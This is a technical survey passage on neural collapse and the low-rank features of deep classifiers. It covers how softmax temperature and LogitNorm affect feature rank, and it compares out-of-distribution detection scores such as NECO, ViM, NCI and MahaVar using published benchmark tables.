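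Learning speed also favors a lower rank in deep models. Suppose each of the L+1 factors contributes a to one singular value of their product, so that the singular value is a^{L+1}. While the logits are small, a grows at a rate proportional to a^L. For L = 1, a grows at the same percentage rate in all directions, so their proportions stay the same. For L = 3, a grows eight times as fast in a direction where it starts twice as large, so the gap between strong and weak directions widens. Garrod and colleagues prove that collapse is unstable near the origin in deep models, and that the unstable region expands with L. Random initialization in a very wide network counteracts this effect by making the early logits resemble a simplex frame.

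### Residual networks

These results concern plain products of matrices, but most modern networks have shortcuts around their layers. For ResNets and transformers with layer normalisation, the theorem mentioned earlier from *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) instead suggests collapse at great depth. The paper's experiments on images also showed more collapse in deeper networks.

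The theorems are compatible because shortcuts change how the penalty depends on depth. In a plain product, every layer has to carry every direction, so each direction adds to the penalty at every layer. A residual block adds a correction to its input, so features pass through unchanged even if the block's weights are zero. Roughly, if L blocks with one weight matrix each share a fixed total correction, each matrix has size about 1/L, and the squared sizes sum to about 1/L. As L grows, the blocks' penalty vanishes and only the last layer's penalty remains, as in a single-layer model with features of fixed length.

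With two matrices per block, each has size about 1/√L, so the sum of their squares no longer vanishes as L grows. In that case, the theorem requires weight decay that weakens with depth. The low-rank optima are therefore most relevant to networks that end in several plain fully connected layers.

### Small logits and high temperature

In standard networks, the stronger evidence for ranks below C−1 comes from changing the softmax temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax. For the logits 2, 0 and 0 used earlier, T = 10 lowers the probability of the first class from 0.79 to 0.38. Training at a high temperature is equivalent to starting with small logits, since both make the initial probabilities nearly uniform. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found that training at a high temperature can lead to logits of much lower rank than neural collapse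 predicts.

At the start, every example then has a loss of about log C, and the loss can fall substantially only if the logits grow. The size of a product of matrices depends on the size of each matrix and on how closely the strongest output directions of one layer match the strongest input directions of the next. Masarczyk and colleagues tracked this match in a network with eight hidden layers trained on CIFAR10. At high temperature, the top directions aligned across layers early in training, while in the ordinary network they hardly aligned.

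Once the layers are aligned, their top singular values multiply, so the strongest direction grows exponentially with depth. Around epoch 8, two more directions began to grow, while the rest remained smaller. The lost rank is then harder to recover, because the gradient of a layer's weights cannot have a higher rank than the features entering the layer.

This resembles the unequal growth that Garrod and colleagues derive for linear networks. At a temperature of 100, the logits must be 100 times larger to produce the same softmax output as at a temperature of 1, which probably gives the strong directions more time to outgrow the weak ones. The deep network in this experiment was trained without weight decay, so a penalty on the factors cannot explain its loss of rank.

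Masarczyk and colleagues measured the numerical rank of the logits over the training set. They also trained linear probes on each layer's features to classify a different dataset, such as house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR. The probe loss in the table is the drop in probe accuracy from the best layer to the last, as a percentage of the best.

| Training data | Network | Logit rank, ordinary | Logit rank, high temperature | Probe loss, ordinary | Probe loss, high temperature |
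|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet-18 | 99 | 59 | 19% | 50% |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 42 | 6% | 52% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 512 | 122 | 5% | 23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

The ordinary ResNet-34 on ImageNet has rank 512 because its features have only 512 dimensions. All the other ordinary networks except the ImageNet ResNet-50 reach exactly C−1. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR100, the rank fell only at extreme temperatures. In a separate series of runs, the ResNet-18 had rank 99 at T = 10, 94 at T = 100 and 57 at T = 200.

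The cutoff for the numerical rank typically depends on the largest singular value, so growth in the top direction can drop another direction from the count even if that direction's variance has not shrunk. These ranks are also computed on the logits, so they leave out the residual subspace.

The low rank does not explain the probe losses well. On CIFAR10, the probe loss nearly doubled while the rank stayed at nine. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR100, raising T from 1 to 10 tripled the probe loss, from 10% to 30%, before the rank fell. VGG-19, which starts with much smaller logits than the ResNets, had a rank of 73 on CIFAR100 and a probe loss of 58% even in ordinary training. High temperature lowered its rank to 45, but its probe loss fell slightly, to 53%. Temperature clearly changes what the last layers retain, an instance of the tunnel effect, but the logit rank does not reliably indicate how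 much.

Other choices also affect the rank through the size of the initial logits. When Masarczyk and colleagues initialised the eight-layer network with smaller random weights, it ended with lower rank. When they adjusted the temperature so that every initialisation gave the same logit size, the final ranks were nearly the same. Layer normalisation prevented the loss of rank even when the logits started small.

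### Detection results at high temperature

Masarczyk and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with NECO, a score designed around the geometry of neural collapse. They trained on one of the two CIFAR datasets and used the other as OOD data. The vision transformer (ViT-B) had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| ID data → OOD data | Network | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, high temperature | FPR@95, ordinary | FPR@95, high temperature |
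|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 → CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 63.7% | 77.0% | 90.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR100 → CIFAR10 | ResNet-34 | 62.4% | 76.4% | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR100 → CIFAR10 | ViT-B | 92.4% | 94.0% | 40.0% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR10 → CIFAR100 | ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 87.5% | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR10 → CIFAR100 | ResNet-34 | 74.0% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR10 → CIFAR100 | ViT-B | 98.1% | 98.3% | 9.5% | 8.9% |

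High temperature improved detection in every comparison, by 10 to 14 points of AUROC for the ResNets. Across the networks tested, better detection was associated with lower probe accuracy on other datasets, and the paper concludes that temperature controls a trade-off between the two.

The gains look smaller next to other scores, because NECO did poorly on the ordinary ResNets. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 87.2% and an FPR@95 of 53.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR10 → CIFAR100 task, using the largest softmax probability as the score. NECO achieved about the same after high-temperature training. The temperature experiment shows that temperature makes the features suit NECO better, but it does not establish that detection improves over what a simple score already achieves on an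 ordinary network.

### LogitNorm and its extension

LogitNorm is a training method meant to improve detection by preventing overconfidence. It removes the length of the logit vector from the loss by computing the softmax of

z / (τ‖z‖),

where τ is a fixed temperature.

Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm causes dimensional collapse. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10 with LogitNorm, several singular values of the feature covariance approached zero, and the features concentrated in a few dominant directions. In a separate network with two-dimensional features, images of house numbers landed near the origin. Ding and colleagues call this origin collapse and argue that LogitNorm encourages it because the length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the features. This argument accounts for the short features better than for the lost dimensions.

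Their extension, ELogitNorm, replaces τ‖z‖ with the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class p and each other class:

D(h) = (1/(C−1)) Σ_{i≠p} |(w_p − w_i)·h + b_p − b_i| / ‖w_p − w_i‖.

This method has no temperature to tune. Ding and colleagues argue that it avoids collapse because D is zero on a whole subspace, whereas the feature length is zero only at the origin. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, that subspace has 512 − 10 + 1 = 503 dimensions. The contrast is weaker than it looks because LogitNorm divides by the length of the logits, which can also be zero throughout a subspace of about 500 dimensions, since moving a feature within the residual subspace doesn't change the logits.

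The measurements are more convincing. The singular values were more even under ELogitNorm, and detection improved in most comparisons. The table gives AUROC with the largest softmax probability as the score, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
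|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR10 | far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR100 | near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR100 | far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet | far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets despite the lost dimensions, but it made near-OOD detection worse on three of them. ELogitNorm recovered part of the lost near-OOD performance on CIFAR100 and ImageNet-200, and did better than plain cross-entropy on ImageNet. It also worked with more scores, whereas LogitNorm did badly with some that modify the features before scoring them.

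After 200 epochs on CIFAR100, accuracy on the original classes was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm changes both the scaling of the loss and the spectrum of the features, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the recovered dimensions.

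## Where unfamiliar inputs land in a collapsed feature space

Neural collapse describes where a network maps its training images. An unfamiliar image can land anywhere in the d-dimensional feature space, and whether a detector can flag it depends on where it lands.

### Three places to land

Let P be the projection onto the class subspace. Any feature vector splits into two perpendicular pieces,

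h = Ph + (I − P)h,

the class part and the residual part, and their squared lengths add up to ‖h‖². When the classifier weights point along the centred class means (NC3), the logits depend only on the class part.

This example has ten classes, with the global mean at the origin and centred class means of length 1. The logits are scaled so that a training image gets a probability of 94%, as in the earlier example with α = 4.9, and the class part always points directly at one of the class means.

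| Feature | Class part | Residual part | Total length | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 94% |
| OOD, falls short | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 21% |
| OOD, points away | 0.18 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 21% |
| OOD, inside a class cluster | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 94% |
| OOD, long in both parts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 94% |

An OOD input falls short when its feature vector lies near the origin. It points away when the vector has a normal length but lies mostly outside the class subspace. Both cases produce low softmax confidence, so the softmax cannot distinguish them. An input inside a class cluster matches the training features in both its class-subspace component and its residual, so no score computed from the penultimate features can detect it. The last row is a mixed case in which softmax confidence is high but the residual shows that the input is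 OOD.

In most image networks, the global mean is far from the origin, so all training features have roughly the same residual part. An unfamiliar input then stands out in the residual subspace only if its residual part differs from that shared value.

### Falling short

Each layer multiplies its input activations φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies a nonlinear function σ such as the ReLU. Training strengthens W along the directions that training images use, which often leaves it with a few large singular values and many small ones. An unfamiliar image tends to produce activations that lie partly outside the strong directions. W nearly erases that part, so the next layer receives a shorter vector, and the same thing happens there. The biases do not depend on the input, so they make up a growing share of the activations. In the extreme case a layer computes σ(b), so the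 output is the same for every such image.

The shrinkage compounds with depth. If each of five layers keeps half of the squared length, the feature ends up at 0.5^{2.5} ≈ 0.18 of its normal length. At that length, the top probability in the table drops from 94% to 21%.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) proposed that networks with high-dimensional inputs commonly move toward a constant output as inputs become less like the training data. They add that this output is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. With cross-entropy, that guess gives each class its frequency in the training set, or 10% each for ten balanced classes.

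Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, using ResNet and VGG-style networks for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. The networks minimised cross-entropy, squared error or a Gaussian loss, for which a network predicts both a value and its standard deviation. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data and used the classifier's average confidence as a score. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means perfect separation. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

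With the Gaussian loss, the predicted variance increased with the shift, towards the constant solution and away from zero. This is evidence against the idea that networks simply produce smaller outputs for unfamiliar inputs, which could explain the trend with cross-entropy.

Kang and colleagues then examined a four-layer network on rotated MNIST digits and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 images with added noise. In the later layers, the squared length of Wφ shrank as the images became less like the training data, and it shrank more with each layer. The share of φ along the top singular directions of W also fell. When they replaced the input of a late layer with zeros, so that only the biases contributed, the network's output closely matched the optimal constant solution. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions, as did smaller networks with batch normalisation,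 layer normalisation or neither.

In these measurements, an activation vector that points away from the strong directions of W at one layer becomes a short vector at the next. Only the linear classifier follows the penultimate layer, so misalignment that first appears there is still visible as a long residual part.

Their theory covers deep ReLU networks that separate two classes. Under gradient flow, the weight matrices of a deep, wide network approach rank one, which matches the C−1 = 1 feature dimension that neural collapse predicts for two classes. If an input's activations at any layer are nearly orthogonal to that layer's dominant direction, the output is small. If the last layer has a bias, the bias depends only on the training points nearest the decision boundary, so it approximates the best constant guess only if those points have the same class balance as the whole training set.

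A drift towards a known constant can be useful even without a detector. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network to predict the reward of each action, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is below the reward for abstaining, so a network that drifts to the constant abstains. The network abstained more often as noise increased. An ordinary classifier can't abstain, so it still outputs a label when it drifts to its constant.

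### Exceptions and limits

The pattern fails for some inputs. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The altered digits had longer representations than the originals throughout the network, and the predictions moved further from the constant. They attribute this to the attack aligning the representation with the weights.

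The other exception comes from a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs shortened the features, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, lengthened them and raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input can still have a long feature if it contains plenty of the patterns the network responds to.

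The experiments are also limited as evidence about detection. Most of the shifted datasets keep the training classes and change their appearance, whereas a detector has to recognise new classes. For the Amazon reviews dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident about their mistakes, so this selection alone would bring predictions closer to the constant.

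The results are also averages over whole datasets. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that networks differing only in their random initialization gave the same OOD input low, high or intermediate softmax entropy. Predictions on a test set can therefore move towards the constant on average while a fair number of its images still get confident predictions.

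Ding and colleagues offer more direct evidence about the penultimate layer. In their two-dimensional feature space, images of house numbers landed near the origin, not along the boundaries between classes, even with plain cross-entropy and without LogitNorm. But ten classes in two dimensions leave no residual subspace for features to point into. In a 512-dimensional layer, the features of the same images could keep their length and point into the residual subspace instead.

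### Pointing away

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, looked for features that turn aside. For a set of OOD images with mean feature μ_OOD, they computed its average absolute cosine with the class means,

(1/C) Σ_c |μ_c·μ_OOD| / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖).

They propose that this tends to zero late in training, a tendency they call NC5, or ID/OOD orthogonality. If it reached exactly zero, μ_OOD would be perpendicular to every class mean, and therefore to all differences between them, so it would have no class part. Their detection score, also called NECO, relies on this by comparing the length of a feature's class part with that of the whole feature.

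To test the claim, they trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps on CIFAR10. At regular intervals they measured the cosine for two OOD datasets, CIFAR100 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The cosine settled at low values for both networks, and much lower for the transformer. Training on CIFAR100 instead gave similar results.

Whether a low cosine is remarkable depends on the network. Two random directions in the transformer's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so near-orthogonality is easy to get. Pretraining also contributes to low values. When Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on ImageNet, the cosine started at 0.2 or less for every OOD dataset and fell only slightly. A transformer they trained from scratch on CIFAR10 ended with slightly higher values than the pretrained ones.

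Exact orthogonality is much more restrictive for the ResNet-18, because the formula does not subtract the global mean and the ResNet's features cannot be negative. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so OOD images would have to activate only units that are zero for every training image. This may be why the ResNet levelled off higher than the transformer, whose features can take either sign.

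A near-zero cosine between the OOD mean and the class means is weak evidence of where individual inputs land, in any network. Suppose the global mean is at the origin and the ten class means have length 1. Suppose also that the OOD features are split evenly among the class means, each shifted by the same vector of length 0.01 in the residual subspace. The class means cancel in the average, so μ_OOD equals the shift, and its cosine with every class mean is zero. NC5 then holds exactly, even though every OOD image lies 0.01 from a class mean.

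Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that what holds for the mean may not hold for single images. To connect the two, they suggest that OOD images form a loose cluster of their own, perpendicular to the simplex frame. To support this, they computed NC1 for the OOD images alone, using their own class labels. It rose or levelled off at a high value, which they interpret as the OOD classes merging into one group. But a high NC1 also means that images scatter widely compared with the distances between their class means, and a mean describes scattered images poorly.

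They also plotted the transformer's features on the first two principal components, where OOD images from several datasets gathered around the origin. Many individual images therefore have only a small class component in those two directions. But we can't tell from the plot whether their feature vectors are short or point away from the class subspace, because a long vector in the residual subspace would also appear at the origin.

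### Landing inside a class cluster

A network can also map an OOD input onto the features of a training class. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls this feature collapse. The term is easy to confuse with neural collapse, which concerns only training images.

Their illustration uses two classes, each a blob of points in the plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point that had been far from both blobs landed on top of one of them. Neural collapse would also produce a line, since two classes need only C−1 = 1 dimension. A point can move any distance in a direction that the network ignores without changing its feature.

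The paper's proof concerns a Gaussian process on top of the features, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The model's training objective includes the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training features. This term falls when the features line up or coincide, so minimising it pulls them together. Like the unconstrained features model, the proof covers only training points. The evidence that OOD inputs land among them comes from observing trained networks.

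Mukhoti and colleagues saw the same thing on images. After training, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of each class and used the density as a score, with low density marking an input as unfamiliar. They trained on MNIST with many ambiguous digits added and used clothing images from FashionMNIST as OOD inputs. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no shortcut connections, but not in a ResNet-18 whose training limited how far each layer could stretch its input.

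### Networks that preserve distances

The limit on stretching belongs to a remedy that several groups adopted around 2020. It asks the feature map to respect distances between inputs, in both directions:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound keeps different inputs from sharing a feature, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. The usual method combines residual connections with spectral normalisation, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as normalising each weight matrix by its largest singular value throughout training. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), an early source of the method, uses it rather than alternatives because it is simple and barely affects the architecture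 or the optimisation.

A residual block computes x + f(x). If f stretches distances by at most a factor L below 1, the block preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of the distance between any two inputs, so different inputs stay apart. This guarantee weakens over many blocks: with L = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth. Mukhoti and colleagues allowed each weight matrix a largest singular value of up to 3 in their experiment with ambiguous digits, which is too high for the guarantee to apply.

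No network of the usual shape can satisfy the lower bound for all inputs, because no map into fewer dimensions can preserve distances everywhere. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and the Wide ResNet used by van Amersfoort and colleagues has 640 features. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves only that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its coarse structure. Two images that differ only in fine detail may still have the same features.

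The lower bound also conflicts with neural collapse. Different training images of the same class must have different features, so the total within-class variance of the features is at least K_L² times that of the images. NC1 can hold exactly only if K_L is zero.

The first results came from Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who trained two kinds of Gaussian process classifier on CIFAR10, with SVHN as OOD data. With the constraint, the AUROC rose from 49.8% (about chance) to 95.9% for one kind and from 87.6% to 95.8% for the other. The constrained networks were Wide ResNets and the unconstrained ones were VGG-19s, so the comparison also changed the architecture.

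Mukhoti and colleagues separated the two changes, averaging over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC of their density score.

| Training data | OOD data | VGG-16 | VGG-16, spectral norm. | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, spectral norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 89.3% | 89.6% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 86.6% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
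| CIFAR100 | SVHN | 75.7% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR100 | Tiny ImageNet | 74.3% | 74.1% | 78.1% | 83.1% |

Most of the gain comes from switching to a Wide ResNet, which has residual connections but is also a more accurate classifier. Spectral normalisation adds almost nothing to VGG-16, which has no residual connections for it to work with. In the Wide ResNet, it adds 0 to 2 points in four of the five comparisons and 5 points in the other.

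Later tests were even less favourable. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared ResNet-18 networks with no constraint, with residual connections and with the full two-sided constraint. The constraint reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. It improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR10, but not significantly on CIFAR100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images. It also lowered accuracy on shifted data. For example, a network that had to preserve colour did worse on coloured digits after training on grey ones.

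Better features helped more in their experiments. With the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues on CIFAR100, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 90.2 on OOD detection, averaged over five OOD datasets. The same network pretrained on CIFAR100 alone scored 81.7. A network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of things is presumably insensitive to fewer differences between inputs.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied the regularisation strength and found that, for some techniques, it correlated only weakly with detection performance. They also point out that the constraint needs a fixed measure of distance between inputs, and that a good one is hard to choose for images. Spectral normalisation uses the ordinary distance between pixel values, so a photograph shifted by a few pixels can be further from the original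 than a photograph of something else.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects to the upper bound. It argues that, for random Gaussian inputs, a function that stretches distances less gives values more tightly concentrated around their mean, so a small K_U should make feature collapse worse. The concentration result is standard, but shrinking all features by the same factor also concentrates the values, without changing the relative positions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The objection therefore holds only if the constraint shrinks some differences more than others.

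### Near and far inputs

Far OOD inputs more often have features that are short or point away from the class clusters, while near OOD inputs more often land inside a cluster. A new class that resembles the familiar ones shares the shapes and textures that the layers amplify, so its features have about the same length and direction as theirs. House numbers, which are far OOD for a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, share fewer of those shapes and textures.

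The measurements are mostly consistent with this. In the table above, the density score of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR10 separates house numbers better than CIFAR100 images, 97.9% against 91.3%. In networks that Ben Ammar and colleagues trained on CIFAR100, NC1 was consistently lower for CIFAR10 images than for the other OOD datasets, which suggests that the CIFAR10 classes stayed partly separated. They attribute this to CIFAR100 containing all the CIFAR10 labels. The two datasets share no classes, but CIFAR100 has similar ones, such as wolves and pickup trucks.

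The hardest cases come from ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool detectors. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 59.4%, and softmax entropy was near chance at 50.7%.

An input's distance from the training data, whether judged by eye or measured in pixels, is only a rough guide to where its feature lands. FashionMNIST images look very different from MNIST digits, but they still landed among the digits in LeNet and VGG-16. For the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR100, house numbers were hardly easier to detect than Tiny ImageNet, at 75.7% against 74.3%. Adversarial digits, which are almost identical to real ones in their pixels, had longer features than the originals. An input that differs from the training data only in ways the network ignores will have a similar feature, and a network trained on a single kind of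 image may ignore many differences.

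## Detection scores built on the collapsed geometry

Most of the detection scores below are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. Older ones use the logits or distances to training features. Newer ones split each feature vector into its class part and its residual part and treat the two differently. The section ends with two training methods intended to make unfamiliar inputs easier to score.

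### Scores from logits and distances

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability,

MSP(x) = max_c p_c.

The energy score combines all the logits without normalising them:

Energy(x) = T · log Σ_c exp(z_c / T),

usually with T = 1. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy nearly equals that logit. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so energy keeps information about the size of the logits that the softmax discards.

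The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the spread within classes:

Maha(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse covariance divides the squared deviation along each principal direction by the training variance in that direction. A deviation of 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.01 therefore counts as much as a deviation of 10 where it is 1. A collapsed network has many directions with almost no training variance, and tiny deviations there can dominate the sum over directions. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds 0.001 to every variance to keep the inverse stable. A variant called Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to length 1.

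The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the class clusters. It also scales features to length 1, writing ĥ = h/‖h‖, and takes the distance to the k-th closest training feature:

KNN(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖.

### ViM: the residual as an extra logit

Moving a feature within the residual subspace does not change the logits, so MSP and energy cannot detect such a move. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds this missing information to the logits. Let P be the projection onto the top D principal components of the training features. ViM computes the length of the rest of the feature and turns it into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

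z_0 = α · ‖(I − P)h‖.

The factor α brings z_0 to the scale of the real logits. It can be set to the average largest logit on the training set divided by the average residual length. The detector then applies the softmax to all C+1 logits and uses the probability of the extra class as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. This ranks inputs in the same order as z_0 minus the energy, so an input looks more unfamiliar when its residual is long and its real logits are small.

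In experiments by Ben Ammar and colleagues with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR100, the residual length alone had an average AUROC of 59.2%, compared with 76.9% for ViM, which combines it with the logits.

ViM's principal subspace need not be the class subspace. Kim and Yoon chose its dimension D from 64, 128 and 256 by validation, and the best values were 128 for CIFAR10, 64 for CIFAR100 and 256 for ImageNet. Complete collapse would suggest dimensions of 9, 99 and 999. For CIFAR100 and ImageNet, ViM's residual therefore includes directions that separate the classes.

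### NECO: a ratio of lengths

NECO compares the part of a feature that lies in the principal subspace with the whole feature:

NECO(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

The ratio is 1 for a feature inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that the ratio is 0 for the mean feature of an OOD dataset if NC1, NC2 and their orthogonality property hold. This implies little about individual inputs, as the earlier example of class means cancelling in an average shows.

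For vision transformers they multiply the ratio by the largest logit, because they found the ratio alone needed calibration there. They say the multiplication also helps when the network has fewer feature dimensions than classes. The class means can then span the whole space, and a ratio computed on their full span would be 1 for every input.

The table gives the average AUROC they report, over two OOD datasets for CIFAR and five for ImageNet, and the FPR@95 of NECO.

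| Training data | Network | MSP | Energy | ViM | NECO | NECO, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 88.6% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet-18 | 76.3% | 75.8% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR10 | ViT-B | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR100 | ViT-B | 91.7% | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 27.5% |
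| ImageNet | SwinV2-B | 78.8% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 59.2% |

NECO's lead over ViM is largest on the ResNet-18 and SwinV2. Because NECO includes the largest logit, the fairest way to test its ratio on transformers is to compare NECO with that logit alone. On ImageNet, adding the ratio lowered FPR@95 by 5.6 points for the ViT and 8.0 points for the SwinV2.

On the ResNet-18, an older score called NuSA did almost as well, with 90.7% on CIFAR10 and 79.4% on CIFAR100. NuSA also compares part of the feature with the whole, but it defines the subspaces with the classifier weights instead of the principal components.

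The CIFAR100 average also obscures a difference between near and far OOD data. On house numbers, which are far OOD, NECO scored 88.6% and MSP 77.3%, but on CIFAR10 images, which are near OOD, NECO scored 70.3% and MSP 75.4%. Scores also vary between training runs. For CIFAR10 against CIFAR100, NECO scored 86.6% here with a ResNet-18, but 77.8% in the ordinary network that Masarczyk and colleagues trained for the same task.

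### NCI: alignment with the predicted class

If NC1 and NC3 hold, a training feature minus the global mean equals its class mean m_c, which points along the weight vector w_c. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, build a score called NCI on this alignment. For predicted class c,

NCI(x) = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖_1,

where ‖h‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. They choose α with random-noise images standing in for OOD inputs.

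The cosine has a close relation to NECO. When w_c lies in the class subspace, only the class part of h − μ_G contributes to its product with w_c, so

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) = [class part / total length] × [cosine between the class part and w_c].

The first factor is the NECO ratio for centred features. The second factor drops when the part of the feature in the class subspace points between classes. With ten classes in a simplex frame, a feature halfway between two class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each, while its NECO ratio can still be 1. NCI also takes less computation, since it needs one inner product where ViM and NECO need a projection. On ImageNet it took 6.84 milliseconds per image, against 9.55 for ViM and NECO and 10.31 for KNN.

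The second term relies on the common observation that ID features lie further from the origin than OOD features. Liu and Qin attribute this to NC2, arguing that training features must spread out to form a simplex frame, while nothing pushes the features of unseen inputs outwards.

The simplex frame does not fully explain short OOD features, because NC2 fixes the frame's shape but not its size. The size comes from cross-entropy, which rewards larger logits, and from weight decay, which limits them. The frame is also centred on the global mean, which can lie far from the origin. The progressive shortening that Kang and colleagues measured across layers is another explanation, and it does not involve the frame.

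The benefit of the norm term also varies. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised the average AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6% and lowered FPR@95 from 45.6% to 39.3%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, it left the AUROC at 90.5% and the FPR@95 at 36.3%. On ImageNet transformers, full NCI reached an AUROC of 93.6% with a ViT-B/16 and 81.0% with a Swin v2, compared with 93.3% and 75.8% for ViM. The norm also helps other scores, raising the AUROC of KNN on the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 82.4% to 86.4%.

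### MahaVar: the spread of the distances

Kim and Yoon sorted the Mahalanobis distances from each input to all the class means. An ID input was close to one mean and about equally far from all the others. For an OOD input, the nearest distance stood out less, so the distances varied less. Their score adds this variance to Mahalanobis++:

MahaVar(x) = −min_c D_c + α · Var_c(D_c),

where D_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the length-1 feature to the mean of class c.

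For ordinary squared distances and an exact simplex frame, the variance has a simple meaning. Suppose the features are centred and scaled to length 1, and the class means have length R and sum to zero. Then

‖ĥ − μ_c‖² = 1 + R² − 2 ĥ·μ_c,

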